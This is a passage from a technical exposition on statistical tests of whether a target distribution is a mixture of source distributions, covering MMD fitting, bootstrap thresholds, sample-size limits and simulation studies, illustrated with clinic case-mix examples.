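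Two independent examples from the mixture come from sources i and j with probability wᵢwⱼ, so the squared distance between the mixture and the target is

$$G^2(w) = \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j A_{ij} - 2\sum_i w_i b_i + c.$$

Here Aᵢⱼ is the average similarity between an example from source i and one from source j, bᵢ is the average similarity between source i and the target, and c is the average similarity between two target examples. The operator minimises this function over weights that are non-negative and sum to one. This is a convex quadratic programme, so standard solvers find the global minimum. Once the average similarities have been computed, there is only one unknown weight per source, however many records there are.

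For the clinics, let the kernel be 1 if two patients have the same case type and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is 0.46 within the first clinic, 0.38 within the second and 0.26 between them. The fourth clinic has an average similarity of 0.355 to the first, 0.315 to the second and 0.345 to itself. With weight w on the first clinic, the function becomes

$$G^2(w) = 0.32\,w^2 - 0.32\,w + 0.095.$$

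The squared gap is smallest at w = 0.5, where it is 0.015, so the gap is about 0.12. With this kernel, the MMD is the Euclidean distance between the lists of shares, so it equals the length of the residual (−0.05, +0.10, −0.05) found earlier. A kernel for images or long records works the same way but compares many more features than the case type.

With real data, averages over pairs of records replace the exact similarities. In *Optimally-weighted Estimators of the Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Likelihood-Free Inference*, Bharti, Naslidnyk and colleagues (2023) write the squared MMD as a quadratic function of weights, one for each example a model generates. The mixture test is the special case in which all the records from a source share its weight equally. A common way of computing the averages also pairs each record with itself, which makes the estimated gap somewhat too large, especially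 in small samples. Gaps estimated from simulated data sets of the same sizes have the same bias, so a threshold set by simulation allows for it.

Researchers already use this minimisation to estimate class proportions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes one such method, kernel mean matching, and compares it with the paper's own. Estimating proportions requires only the weights at the minimum, but a mixture test also requires the size of the remaining distance.

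### Why an ordinary p-value is wrong after fitting

It is tempting to treat the fitted mixture as a fixed distribution and run an ordinary test of whether the target differs from it. But the fit has already used the target data to bring the mixture closer. Write w* for the true weights, ŵ for the fitted ones and Q̂ for the target sample. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_{\hat w}, \hat Q) \le \mathrm{MMD}^2(P_{w^*}, \hat Q),$$

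because ŵ minimises the distance to the sample. The threshold of an ordinary test is right for the larger quantity. It is therefore too high for the smaller one, and the test misses departures that it should detect.

Pearson's chi-squared statistic is the sum, over all case types, of the squared difference between the observed and expected counts divided by the expected count. For three case types and a mixture fixed in advance, the 5% threshold in large samples is 5.99. Fitting one weight lowers it to 3.84. An operator who still uses 5.99 after fitting has a false-alarm rate of 1.4% instead of 5%, and will accept a target with a statistic of 5 that the correct test rejects. If the 200 patients from the fourth clinic matched its true shares exactly, the statistic would be 9.5, above both thresholds.

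Fitting the weights on half of the target data and testing on the other half raises the false-alarm rate to about 14% at the threshold of 5.99. The fit can no longer shrink the statistic, but the fitted weights are slightly wrong, and this error tends to increase the statistic on the second half. Fitting on most of the data and testing on a small part reduces these false alarms but also reduces power.

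Key and colleagues use all the data both to fit the weights and to measure the gap, and they set the threshold with a parametric bootstrap. The operator draws many new target samples from the fitted mixture, each as large as the real one, then refits the weights to each sample and records the remaining gap. The threshold is the value that 5% of these gaps exceed. Refitting shrinks the simulated gaps in the same way that fitting shrinks the observed one. Key and colleagues prove that, for the MMD, the simulated gaps have the correct distribution in large samples.

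The wild bootstrap saves time by fitting the weights only once. It draws one sample from the fitted mixture and pairs each of its examples with a target example. Then it gives each pair a random sign, recomputes the MMD and repeats this with new signs. A negative sign amounts to swapping the two members of a pair, which should not matter if both come from the same distribution. Since the method never refits the weights, its threshold is too high. Key and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate stays strictly below the chosen level in large samples, so the test is valid but conservative.

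They expect the parametric bootstrap to need more computation than the other method, by a factor of about the number of simulations. On a graphics processor that ran all the simulations in parallel, though, it took only about 5 milliseconds for 100 examples, against 1 for the other method. The parametric bootstrap had more power in small samples. Power was similar in large samples, where they suggest the faster method. The extra time matters most for models that are slow to fit. Fitting mixture weights takes only a small quadratic programme, so there is less reason to avoid the parametric bootstrap here.

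Key and colleagues also warn that their method tests the fitting procedure along with the model. If an optimiser stops at poor parameters, the remaining distance is large and the test may reject a correct model. This is much less of a concern when fitting mixture weights, because that problem is convex. Their warning about the choice of kernel still applies, because a kernel that barely separates two distributions can hide a real gap and give poor weights.

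### Sources known only from samples

Key and colleagues assume a known family of distributions, from which the operator can draw as many examples as needed. A clinic supplies a limited number of records, so the estimates of the source distributions also have sampling error. Bharti and colleagues show that an MMD estimate using n observed examples and m examples from the model has error of order n^(−1/2) + m^(−1/2). Here m is the number of source records, so collecting more target data reduces only the first term.

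In the first example of this section, the operator knew the old clinics' case shares exactly, and a threshold of 6.3 points gave a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose instead that the operator estimates those shares from 100 records at each clinic. The share of type B in their equal mixture then has a standard error of 3.2 points, as large as the standard error of the share among the 200 target patients. If the operator keeps the 6.3-point threshold, the false-alarm rate rises to around 15%.

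The remedy is to simulate the sources as well. The algorithm of Vaz and colleagues draws new labelled samples in each round. For the MMD version, each round can draw records with replacement from every source, keeping the original sample sizes. It can then draw a new target sample from the fitted mixture of the original records. The operator refits the weights and computes the gap as before. Every simulated record is a copy of a source record, so the similarities between source records need computing only once.

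The kernel paper proves its theorems for a known family, so they do not cover this extension. They show that the statistic settles into a stable distribution if the hypothesis is true and grows without limit if it is false, and they also establish the two bootstrap results. Mixtures of known sources can satisfy the theorems' conditions if the weights are unique and the true weights are all positive. Resampling the sources is a natural way to allow for their sampling error, but its validity needs a separate proof. Vaz and colleagues support their version with simulations but do not prove a theorem about its false-alarm rate. An operator with many source domains can also check the calibration by holding some of them out.

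### Weights at zero

Requiring every true weight to be positive excludes many ordinary targets. A new clinic may draw its patients from only two of ten source districts, making the other eight weights zero. Estimates of those weights can only err upwards, and standard limit theory does not apply to them.

*Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) works through a simple case, a mean that cannot be negative. The estimate is the sample mean, or zero if the sample mean is negative. If the true mean is positive, the bootstrap reproduces the normal distribution of the estimation error in large samples. If the true mean is zero, the estimate is zero in about half of all samples and slightly positive in the rest. The bootstrap treats this estimate as the truth, so its distribution of the error is a normal curve cut off at a point that varies from sample to sample, however large the samples are. *Bootstrap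 Methods in Econometrics* (2018) shows that the usual bootstrap, which resamples the data without a model, fails in the same way when the true mean is zero.

Suppose a mixture test uses Pearson's statistic and two known sources, and the target is identical to the second clinic, so the first clinic's true weight is zero. In half of all samples, the best fit would need a negative weight, so the operator has to set the weight to zero and accept a larger gap. The correct threshold is then 5.14, and keeping the usual 3.84 would give a false-alarm rate of 9.8%. The parametric bootstrap simulates from the fitted weight, which is sometimes zero and sometimes slightly positive, so its threshold varies between 3.84 and 5.14 and its false-alarm rate is between 5% and 6.3%. The error is small in this example but may not stay small with many sources.

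A cautious operator can simulate thresholds for a range of possible weights, including weights of zero, and use the largest threshold. For the clinics, this means using 5.14 for every target. The false-alarm rate then falls to 2.3% for targets that draw on both clinics, and the test loses some power for those targets. *Simple Inference on a Simplex-Valued Weight* (2025) provides confidence sets that show which weights are compatible with the data, given that the weights are non-negative and sum to one. A version that estimates the variance by bootstrap is valid but generally conservative. These confidence sets describe the uncertainty in the weights and do not test whether the best mixture fits.

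### More measurements than weights

The test is uninformative if the representation is so coarse that some set of weights always fits. With k + 1 sources there are k free weights, because the weights sum to one. If the operator records only k average scores, there are k equations for k unknowns, which normally have an exact solution whatever the target is.

With two classes and one average score, the solution is the ratio estimator that Vaz and colleagues study,

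$$\hat\theta = \frac{\bar g_Q - \bar g_0}{\bar g_1 - \bar g_0},$$

where the three averages are those of the target, the healthy patients and the sick patients. In the earlier fever example, any target rate between the 10% of the healthy and the 80% of the sick leaves no gap, even if the fevers have an entirely new cause. The only possible sign of trouble is an impossible proportion. A fever rate of 5%, for instance, gives −0.07. Even that may be chance, since 45% of samples of 100 healthy patients contain fewer than ten fevers and so give a negative estimate.

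The same problem arises with three sources and three case types. Add a source clinic with shares (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) to the original two, and consider a target with shares (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The weights 0.875, 0.625 and −0.5 sum to one and reproduce the target exactly, but the target is not a mixture, because only 20% of its cases are type B and every source has at least 30%. When the weights must be non-negative, the fit misses the target by 0.10 in total variation. The quadratic programme gives the first clinic a weight of 0.625. Setting the negative weight to zero and rescaling the others would give it 0.583, which is not the best fit, because removing one source changes the best relative weights for the rest.

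Methods for estimating class proportions often remove negative weights. Vaz and colleagues replace the exact solution with the nearest valid set of weights, which reduces the estimation error. Lipton and colleagues solve a system of equations based on the confusion matrix, which records how often a classifier predicts each class for examples of each true class. They set negative weights to zero because retraining with a negative weight would push the model towards errors on that class. These corrections make sense for estimation, but they remove the only evidence that the fit has failed. An operator who wants to test the fit should therefore check the weights before correcting them.

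It is better to record more measurements. Tasche (2024), in *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation*, notes that for ℓ classes, ℓ − 1 suitable equations and the requirement that the proportions sum to one are enough for a unique solution. A method that divides the scores into many bins has more equations than unknowns, so sample data may have no exact solution. Estimation methods then use the closest approximate solution, and a mixture test measures the remaining mismatch. The test was possible for the table of scores above only because it had three rows, since a single row would have allowed a perfect fit.

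The additional measurements must be independent of the others. Three case types give only two independent shares, and also recording the share of patients who are not type B would add nothing. Lecestre's condition that no source is a weighted sum of the others makes the weights unique, but does not by itself make the fit testable. The three clinics in the last example meet that condition and still leave no extra measurement to test the fit. Comparing whole distributions of scores, or using a kernel on detailed records, usually provides far more measurements than weights.

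### Tests of whether the proportions moved

Some tests for label shift resemble this one but assume that the new domain is a mixture. Lipton and colleagues imagine a model that predicts pneumonia for 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. They assume that the disease looks the same in both months and that the confusion matrix is invertible. Then the proportion of sick patients has changed if and only if the distribution of the model's predictions has changed, so an ordinary two-sample test on the predictions is enough. In January, that test would reject the hypothesis that the proportion is unchanged. A mixture test with healthy and sick patients as its sources would still accept the January data as a mixture, provided that pneumonia looked the same, because a higher proportion of sick patients only changes the weights.

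A test on the model's predictions can also miss a change that shows in its scores. Suppose the labelled population behind the table of scores was 61.5% sick. Then 45% of its scores were at or below 0.50, as in the target. If the model predicts disease for scores above 0.50, it makes the same share of positive predictions in both populations, so a test on those predictions detects no change, even though the scores at the other cut-offs still do not fit any mixture.

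In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues sketch a check of the label-shift assumption. They reweight the labelled examples by the estimated change in class proportions, then measure the MMD between these examples and the target, using more detailed features than the predictions alone. If label shift holds, the MMD should be about as large as the statistical error. They do not say how to set a threshold, but it could be set with a bootstrap that re-estimates the weights and repeats the comparison on each resample.

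With labels from the target, an operator can directly test the assumption that inputs within each class have kept their distribution. Maia Polo and colleagues shuffle records between the source and the target within each class, which should make no difference if the assumption holds. Given enough labelled patients, this test can detect that healthy patients now score like sick ones, a change that a mixture test on unlabelled scores can miss entirely.

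## Proven limits on how small a departure can be detected

The mixture test can miss a target outside the hull if the gap is small compared with the sampling error. In simple cases, a short calculation gives the number of records needed to detect a given gap. For records with many categories, theorists have proved how fast that number must grow, whichever test the operator uses.

Take the two old clinics, with known case shares and one fitted weight, and use Pearson's statistic with its 5% threshold of 3.84. Since every mixture has 30% of type B, only the target's share of that type, written b, counts against the mixture. With N target cases, the statistic is roughly the square of a normal variable that has standard deviation 1 and mean √N(b − 0.30)/√(0.30 × 0.70). The threshold corresponds to a value of 1.96, and a normal variable falls more than 0.84 below its mean 20% of the time. For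 80% power, the mean must therefore be 2.80, which gives

$$N = \frac{2.80^2 \times 0.30 \times 0.70}{(b-0.30)^2} \approx \frac{1.65}{(b-0.30)^2}.$$

At the fourth clinic, where b is 0.40, the test needs about 165 cases. If b were 0.35, it would need about 660. Halving the gap quadruples the required sample because the standard error is proportional to 1/√N. A gap of one percentage point therefore requires about 16,500 cases.

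Sampling error in the sources raises these numbers. Suppose the old clinics supply S records in total, half from each, and the fitted mixture is close to an equal one. Detecting a gap of ten points with 80% power requires roughly 1/N + 1/S = 1/165, where N is the number of target cases. With 100 records from each old clinic, N rises to about 940, and with 80 from each, no number of target cases is enough.

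Recording irrelevant detail also makes a departure harder to detect. If the operator divides the three case types into 101 subtypes, and each type splits in the same proportions at every clinic, the subtypes add sampling error but no information about the departure. Fitting the weight then leaves 99 independent shares instead of one, and detecting the fourth clinic takes about 850 cases instead of 165.

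### Two sources and many categories

Some data have far more categories than this. In *Testing Mixtures of Discrete Distributions*, Aliakbarpour, Kumar and Rubinfeld mention the million most common queries to a search engine. A sample of a few thousand queries would contain only a small fraction of them, so an operator could not estimate every query's share. Testing a hypothesis about the whole distribution can still be feasible, because it takes fewer records than estimating each share.

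The sample needed to test whether a target is uniform over n categories grows with the square root of n, as counting pairs of records that share a category shows. If the target is uniform, N records contain about N²/(2n) such pairs, and this count varies by about its square root. A target at total variation distance ε from uniform produces, on average, at least 1 + 4ε² times as many. The surplus exceeds the random variation once N is larger than about √(2n)/(4ε²).

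Aliakbarpour and her colleagues consider mixtures of two sources. They require a test to be right at least two thirds of the time, both when the target is an exact mixture and when its gap is at least ε. Repeating the test on fresh data and taking the majority answer makes errors rarer.

| What the operator knows about the two sources | Order of the sample size | Growth when n rises from 10,000 to a million |
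|---|---|---|
| Both distributions exactly | √n/ε² | 10 times |
| Samples from both | √n/ε² + n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) | 10 times for the first term, about 21.5 for the second |
| One exactly, the other not at all | At least n/log n, for a fixed ε | About 67 times |

These rates omit constant factors, so they cannot replace a power calculation or a simulation. The first two rates are the best possible and match those for comparing the target with a single distribution, which is known in the first case and sampled in the second. Fitting the unknown weight therefore makes the test harder by at most a constant factor.

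Their method for known sources first learns the weight and then tests the fit. Let S now be the set of categories that are more common in the first source than in the second. If the target is a mixture, its probability on S determines the weight w on the first source:

$$w = \frac{Q(S)-P_2(S)}{P_1(S)-P_2(S)}.$$

For the clinics, S contains only type A. A sample from the third clinic with 42% of type A gives a weight of (0.42 − 0.20)/0.40 = 0.55, whereas the true weight is 0.50. The fitted mixture is 0.02 from the target in total variation, the same as the error in the measured share of S. Because only one share is measured, about 1/ε² records are enough to make this error small, regardless of the number of categories. If the two sources are nearly identical, the weight is uncertain but hardly affects the mixture.

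Testing the fit is harder because the fitted mixture is only close to the target, even when the target is a true mixture. Distinguishing a close fit from a poor one generally takes nearly as many records as there are categories. Efficient tests exist for Euclidean distance, but that distance is more sensitive to differences concentrated in a few categories. Suppose there are 10,000 categories and the sources differ in only two of them. A small error in the fitted weight might put 0.01 too much probability on one and 0.01 too little on the other, a Euclidean distance of 0.014. A real gap of 0.10, spread evenly over all categories, has a Euclidean distance of only 0.002.

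The solution relies on knowing that the harmless error is always proportional to the difference between the sources. Aliakbarpour and her colleagues split each category into equal parts, using more parts where the sources differ more, and assign the category's records to those parts at random. In the example, each of the two categories gets at least 5,000 parts, so the harmless error shrinks to at most 0.0002 in Euclidean distance. Splitting leaves total variation distance unchanged and creates at most 30,000 parts, so the real gap is still at least 0.0011 in Euclidean distance. An existing test can then distinguish the two with a sample of order √n/ε².

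For sources known only from samples, the method minimises a quadratic function of the weight. Let X, Y and Z be the counts of category i in equally large samples from the target and the two sources, and let α be the weight on the second source. The function is

$$f(\alpha)=\sum_i \Bigl[(X_i-(1-\alpha)Y_i-\alpha Z_i)^2-X_i-(1-\alpha)^2Y_i-\alpha^2Z_i\Bigr].$$

Subtracting the counts removes the part of the squared difference that sampling error alone would produce. The result is equivalent to the squared MMD, computed without pairing any record with itself, using a kernel that depends only on whether two records share a category. The minimum can be misleading because the source counts are noisy too, so the method keeps up to five candidate weights and tests each mixture.

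No published theorem appears to give the matching rate for three or more sources known only from samples. Estimating every distribution separately gives a crude upper limit of about n/ε² records from each domain, which is enough to estimate each distribution to within a small fraction of ε. A mixture of estimated sources is at most as inaccurate as the worst of them, so the estimated gap is accurate too. For known sources, *Optimal Testing for Properties of Distributions* (2015) shows that order √n/ε² records can distinguish a target very close to a given distribution in chi-squared distance from one that is far from it in total variation. Using this test to extend the first rate in the table to more known sources would still require a method that first fits the weights accurately enough.

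### When one component is unavailable

The last row of the table applies when the target may contain a limited share of a component that the operator has never observed. The proof uses a known source that is uniform over n categories, so a target contains a share s of that source exactly when every category has probability at least s/n. The operator therefore has to rule out empty categories, but a sample much smaller than n/log n cannot reliably distinguish an empty category from a rare one. In the worst case, deciding whether a known source accounts for part of a target takes nearly as many records as there are categories.

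Restricting the unknown component reduces the number of records needed. Suppose the categories have a natural order, like ages, and the component's probabilities are constant within each of k intervals. Aliakbarpour and her colleagues give a test that uses about √(kn) records, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε.

An operator may instead want to test only the relevant part of a contaminated data set. Black and Ye (2025), in *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries*, point out that unlabelled samples may not be enough for this, however many there are. If the whole data set is uniform, its relevant part may also be uniform, or it may be far from uniform, with the contaminant filling in the missing probability. They therefore let an expert check whether individual records are relevant. If a share λ of the data is relevant,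 testing uniformity with a sample of order n takes only about 1/(ε⁴λ²) checks, however large n is. Choosing which records to check keeps this number low, but they prove that it can't reduce the number of checks in the same way when the task is only to estimate a single proportion.

### Accepting targets that are nearly mixtures

Real domains are rarely exact mixtures. A clinic with 30.1% type B cases has a gap of 0.001 from the nearest mixture of the old clinics. With 1.65 million cases, the test would reject the hypothesis that the clinic is a mixture 80% of the time. Yet under covariate shift, a gap this small can raise the error by at most 0.1 percentage points above that of the nearest mixture.

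A tolerant test accepts targets whose gap is at most ε₁ and rejects those whose gap is at least ε₂, and it may give either answer in between. With three case types, this requires a manageable number of cases. To accept gaps up to 0.05 and reject gaps of 0.10 or more, the operator has to distinguish a target with 35% type B cases from one with 40%. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, this takes about 570 cases, compared with 165 when only exact mixtures need to pass.

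With many categories, tolerance costs much more. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, study the comparison of a target with one known distribution. They prove that the required sample has order

$$\frac{\sqrt n}{\varepsilon_2^2}+n\max(r,\,r^2),\qquad \text{where } r=\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_2^2},$$

except that the second term may be too large by a factor of up to log n. Here ε₁ and ε₂ are sums of absolute differences, which are twice the total variation distance. With no tolerance, only the first term remains. For 10,000 categories, suppose ε₁ is 0.1 and ε₂ is 0.2, the same limits as in the clinic example. The first term is then 2,500 and the second is 62,500, before any reduction by the logarithmic factor and leaving out constants. If ε₁ stays at half of ε₂ while n grows, the required sample grows almost in proportion to n.

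Canonne and colleagues show that allowing a tolerance up to the smaller of 1/√n and ε₂/n^(1/4) does not change the order of the sample size. In the example, this limit is 0.01, or half a percentage point in total variation. Earlier theory had guaranteed only 0.002.

The same obstacle applies to a test against the hull. If all the sources are identical, their hull is a single distribution, so no tolerant mixture test can beat the single-distribution rate in every case. Estimating every distribution separately gives a tolerant test because it estimates the gap itself, and for fixed ε₁ and ε₂ the number of samples it needs is proportional to n. In the worst case, the number of samples needed for substantial tolerance therefore grows at a rate between n/log n and n. This gives an operator who wants to ignore small departures a strong reason to use a few well-chosen categories or scores.

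### How the shape of the null set matters

The smallest detectable departure also depends on the shape of the set allowed under the null hypothesis. *Minimax Euclidean Separation Rates for Testing Convex Hypotheses in R^d* (Blanchard, Carpentier and Gutzeit, 2017) considers d averages measured over N records, each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1/√N. Under the null hypothesis, the true averages lie in a given convex set. The paper studies the separation rate, the order of the smallest Euclidean distance from the set that some test can reliably detect.

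For a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, the rate is 1/√N whatever d is, because only the direction across the boundary matters and errors in other directions have no effect. For a single point, the rate is d^(1/4)/√N, because a departure can go in any direction and the errors in all the measurements interfere. Apart from logarithmic factors, the hardest case is a set in which every average must be zero or less, where the rate is close to √d/√N. A few slightly positive averages would violate this hypothesis, but a test that simply added up the measurements could miss them, because negative values elsewhere are allowed and could cancel them.

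The set's sharp corner contributes to this difficulty. Smoother boundaries can make departures easier to detect, since a smooth surface is nearly flat at small scales. For a ball, the rate moves from that of a single point towards that of a half-space as the radius grows.

In this model, a departure from the hull of a few sources is about as hard to detect as a departure from a single point. Blanchard and colleagues describe a general upper bound, which is the sum of the rate for a single point and the error of estimating a vector known to lie in the null set. With k sources whose averages are known, only k − 1 weights are free, so the estimation error is at most of order √(k − 1)/√N. This error stays below the rate for a single point as long as k is less than about √d, or around 100 sources when d is 10,000 measurements.

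This result covers more than two sources, but only for averages and only when the source averages are known. If each measurement records whether an example belongs to one category, the averages are the category shares and describe the whole distribution. But the errors in these shares are neither independent nor equal, so the result's rates are only a guide. With other measurements, such as the fever rate, the averages can lie in the hull even when the target is not a mixture.

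Where several weights are zero, the hull has a corner, and near it the set of mixtures looks like a cone. *The geometry of hypothesis testing over convex cones* (Wei, Wainwright and Guntuboyina, 2018) studies the likelihood-ratio test for cones, which compares the best fit within the null set with the best fit overall. If the alternative is unrestricted and the errors are normal with equal variance, this test measures the squared distance to the null set, as a mixture test does. The paper shows that the test's sensitivity depends on the size of the cones and on other features of them. For several cones, no test can do better by more than a constant factor, but for a product of simple cones the likelihood-ratio test is not optimal. So the distance to the best-fitting mixture may not give the most sensitive test, even with the right threshold.

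### Deciding which source to sample next

Other work assumes a known target and unknown sources. *Achieving Representative Data via Convex Hull Feasibility Sampling Algorithms* (Niss, Sun and Tewari, 2022) describes a company whose automatic essay scorer gives students from a minority group lower scores than human specialists do. The company wants more high-scoring essays from these students, but does not know how common such essays are at each school. It has to find out, using as few essays as possible, whether any combination of schools would give the desired proportions.

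The problem is to decide whether a known target point lies in the convex hull of the sources' unknown averages. For group shares, this asks whether the target distribution over groups is a mixture of the sources. If the target is outside the hull, some weighted score has a higher average at the target than at every source. For the fourth clinic, a score of 1 for type B and 0 otherwise works, because it averages 0.40 there and 0.30 at both old clinics. Niss and colleagues put a confidence region around each source's average. They conclude that the target is outside the hull once a single score separates it from all the regions, and inside once it lies in the hull of every choice of one point per region.

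With only one share to match, the target is in the hull when at least one source has a lower share and another a higher one. Qiao and Tewari (2023), in *An Asymptotically Optimal Algorithm for the Convex Hull Membership Problem*, find the smallest expected number of samples for this case. For a small error probability δ, it is approximately

$$\ln(1/\delta)\sum_i \frac{1}{d(\mu_i,\gamma)},$$

where γ is the target share, μᵢ is the share at source i, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily samples distinguish the two shares. If the target is inside the hull, the sum includes only the sources with the lowest and highest shares. If it is outside, the sum includes every source, because each of them has to be shown to lie on the same side.

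In their experiments, Qiao and Tewari use seven sources with shares from 0.1 to 0.7. For a target share of 0.25, the formula assigns 86% of the samples to the lowest source, 14% to the highest and none to the others. For a target of 0.9, it assigns samples to every source, from 4% for the lowest to 43% for the highest, which is the hardest to distinguish from the target. Their algorithm is not given the shares in advance. At each step, it draws a plausible set of shares that would put the target in the hull and samples the source with either the lowest or the highest share in that set. It stops when one source is clearly below the target and another clearly above, or when all are clearly on the same side. They prove that the number of samples it uses reaches the limit as δ approaches zero, but leave the problem with several shares partly unsolved.

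With one share, the hull is an interval with room on both sides of the target, so the algorithm can confirm that the target is inside. The old clinics' hull, however, is only a line segment in the plane of possible case shares. An arbitrarily small change in either old clinic's shares could shift the segment off the third clinic, so no finite sample from the old clinics can confirm that the third is an exact mixture of them. The definition of Niss and colleagues also allows a tolerance around the target, and with that tolerance confirmation is possible.

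### Shifts that the weights absorb

A larger sample helps detect only departures that leave the hull. If the third clinic's shares change from (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) to (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), the weight on the first clinic rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and the fit is still exact. A tenth of the patients have moved from type C to type A, but the test is no more likely to reject than before. Such a change can affect a model's error, although for joint mixtures the error cannot exceed the model's error on the worst source.

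Most shifts are partly along the hull and partly away from it. Suppose the third clinic changes to (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) instead. It is then 0.10 from its old distribution in total variation, but adjusting the mixture weights accounts for half of this and leaves a gap of 0.05. The mixture test needs about 660 cases to detect that gap with 80% power. If the operator knew the clinic's old distribution, an ordinary test against it would need about 200.

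Adjusting the weights can account for a shift only up to the end of the segment. If the clinic were at (0.65, 0.30, 0.05), it would still have the right share of type B, but the best fit would put all the weight on the first clinic and leave a gap of 0.05.

Adding a source can never increase the gap, because every old mixture remains available with a weight of zero on the new source. It usually enlarges the set of shifts that the test cannot detect, except when the new source is already a mixture of the others. When the source clinic with shares (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) joins the original two, the hull changes from a line segment to a triangle that covers 8% of all possible combinations of the three case types. The fourth clinic is inside this triangle, so the test can no longer detect it with any number of cases, although 165 were enough before.

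The proportion of directions that the weights can absorb depends on how many categories the operator records. Ten sources leave at most nine free weights, which can absorb any small shift around a target well inside the hull if there are only ten categories. With 1,000 categories, the shares can change in 999 independent directions, so at least 990 remain detectable, although detecting a given gap may then take many more records.

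## Simulated tests of small and structured shifts

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses how the target departs from the sources and so knows the right answer. The experimenter can then check how large a departure must be for a test to detect it, and which kinds of departure the test misses. Most published simulations study tests closely related to the mixture test, but Vaz and colleagues simulated the mixture test itself, using two classes as the sources and one score per example.

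### A change inside one class

Vaz and colleagues simulated two classes, called healthy and sick here to continue the medical example. The labelled data are 20% sick and the target is 60% sick. Sick patients' scores have the same distribution in both, but a parameter γ changes the distribution of healthy patients' scores in the target. The simulations used four families of score distributions: two Gaussians, two exponentials, a Gaussian with an exponential, and two beta distributions. In each family, label shift holds at exactly one value of γ.

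At that value, the test had the intended false-alarm rate of 5%. The paper reports high power whenever the target's scores did not fit a mixture. It shows the power only as curves, without stating the sample sizes, so it is unclear how much data the test needs.

In the Gaussian family, healthy patients' scores in the labelled data have mean 0, sick patients' scores have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. In the target, the healthy mean is γ. The scores fall into three bands: below 0, from 0 to 2, and above 2. Both classes have 47.7% of their scores in the middle band, so every mixture does too, and only a different share in that band is evidence against a mixture. If the operator knows both class distributions exactly, the earlier sample-size formula gives the last column below.

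| Healthy mean in the target (γ) | Target scores in the middle band | Proportion sick estimated from the average score | Target patients for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 34.9% | 40% | 120 |
| −0.5 | 40.7% | 50% | 400 |
| 0 (label shift holds) | 47.7% | 60% | – |
| 0.5 | 53.6% | 70% | 560 |
| 1 | 55.9% | 80% | 290 |
| 1.5 | 53.6% | 90% | 560 |
| 2 | 47.7% | 100% | No number is enough |

A one-point shift in the healthy mean is much easier to detect when it moves away from the sick mean than when it moves towards it. Past γ = 1, a larger change becomes harder to detect, and γ = 2 is the undetectable case described earlier, in which healthy and sick patients have the same score distribution. The curves of Vaz and colleagues dip for the same reason. The exponential family has a similar undetectable case, but the other two families do not, because no value of γ makes their healthy and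 sick distributions the same.

A test on more detailed inputs might detect the change even at γ = 2. If the healthy patients now score like the sick patients but still have normal temperatures, a test on scores and temperatures together can reject the mixture.

### A small change spread over all inputs

A worn sensor can alter every reading slightly. Key and colleagues ran the closest simulations, but their null hypotheses are mostly families of Gaussians, so the results are evidence about the general method of fitting a model and measuring the distance that remains between it and the data, not about mixtures of source domains.

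Key and colleagues compared the MMD with the kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD), a distance that uses the slope of the model's log density instead of samples from the model. In one experiment, the null hypothesis was that the data came from a Gaussian with any mean and a variance of 1, but the data had a different variance. The KSD had more power with both 10 and 200 observations, partly because the MMD version drew only as many samples from the model as there were observations. An operator who has only records from each source would have to estimate the source densities before using the KSD.

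In their comparison of the two bootstraps, the null hypothesis allowed any mean and any variance. As the samples grew, the parametric bootstrap's false-alarm rate settled at 5%, while the wild bootstrap's stayed lower. The parametric bootstrap's small-sample advantage appeared when they tested the KSD on data from a Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. In large samples, both bootstraps reached a power of 1.

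The kernel's width also affected the test's power. With 50 observations and a width set by a standard rule, the parametric bootstrap was somewhat less powerful than tests designed specifically for Gaussians. With a better width, its power was comparable. But that width was chosen using extra data generated from the departure the test was meant to detect, and an operator facing an unknown change cannot generate such data.

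In a more realistic experiment, Key and colleagues used a simulator of two interacting genes that normally runs for 300 time steps. They generated 500 observations from it and tested whether a shorter version could have produced them. Over 20 repetitions, the test rarely rejected versions with 40 steps or more. The simulator has seven adjustable parameters, and refitting them left a difference too small to detect with 500 observations, so the result does not establish that 40 steps are equivalent to 300.

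Mixture weights can also account for part of a uniform shift. Suppose a source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target has the same distribution shifted up by 0.1. A test comparing the target's average with the source's needs about 780 readings for 80% power. If there is also a source with mean 2, a small weight on it accounts for much of the increase, and the three-band test needs about 1,700 readings.

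### A changed relation between features

The relation between two features can change while their averages stay the same. Suppose fever and cough each affect 20% of patients at one source clinic, 80% at another source clinic, and 50% at a target clinic. Within each clinic, the two symptoms are independent.

| Symptoms | First source | Second source | Equal mixture | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
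| Both | 4% | 64% | 34% | 25% |
| Exactly one | 32% | 32% | 32% | 50% |
| Neither | 64% | 4% | 34% | 25% |

An equal mixture of the clinics matches both of the target's symptom rates, so a test that uses only these rates cannot reject the hypothesis that the target is a mixture. But the target is not a mixture, because half of its patients have exactly one symptom, compared with 32% in every mixture. Mixing the clinics creates a correlation between the symptoms, since a patient with a fever probably came from the clinic where coughs are also common. A test that uses each patient's combination of symptoms can detect the difference, and about 53 target patients are enough for 80% power if the source rates are known.

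The same distinction applies to kernels. A kernel that adds up the similarities of separate features compares only each feature's distribution. A Gaussian kernel on the whole record also compares how the features occur together.

Key and colleagues simulated a related change in several dimensions. Their null hypothesis was a multivariate Gaussian, and the data came from multivariate t-distributions, scaled so that the features stayed uncorrelated with variance 1. In such data, each feature has heavier tails, and extreme values of different features tend to occur together. With 50 observations, as the number of features grew, the parametric bootstrap kept its false-alarm rate at 5% but lost some power, while the wild bootstrap became very conservative.

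More recent simulations of ordinary tests do not show one distance to be best for such changes. *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) simulates cases that include several standard models of dependence between two variables, and the ranking of the tests changes from case to case.

### A rare new subgroup

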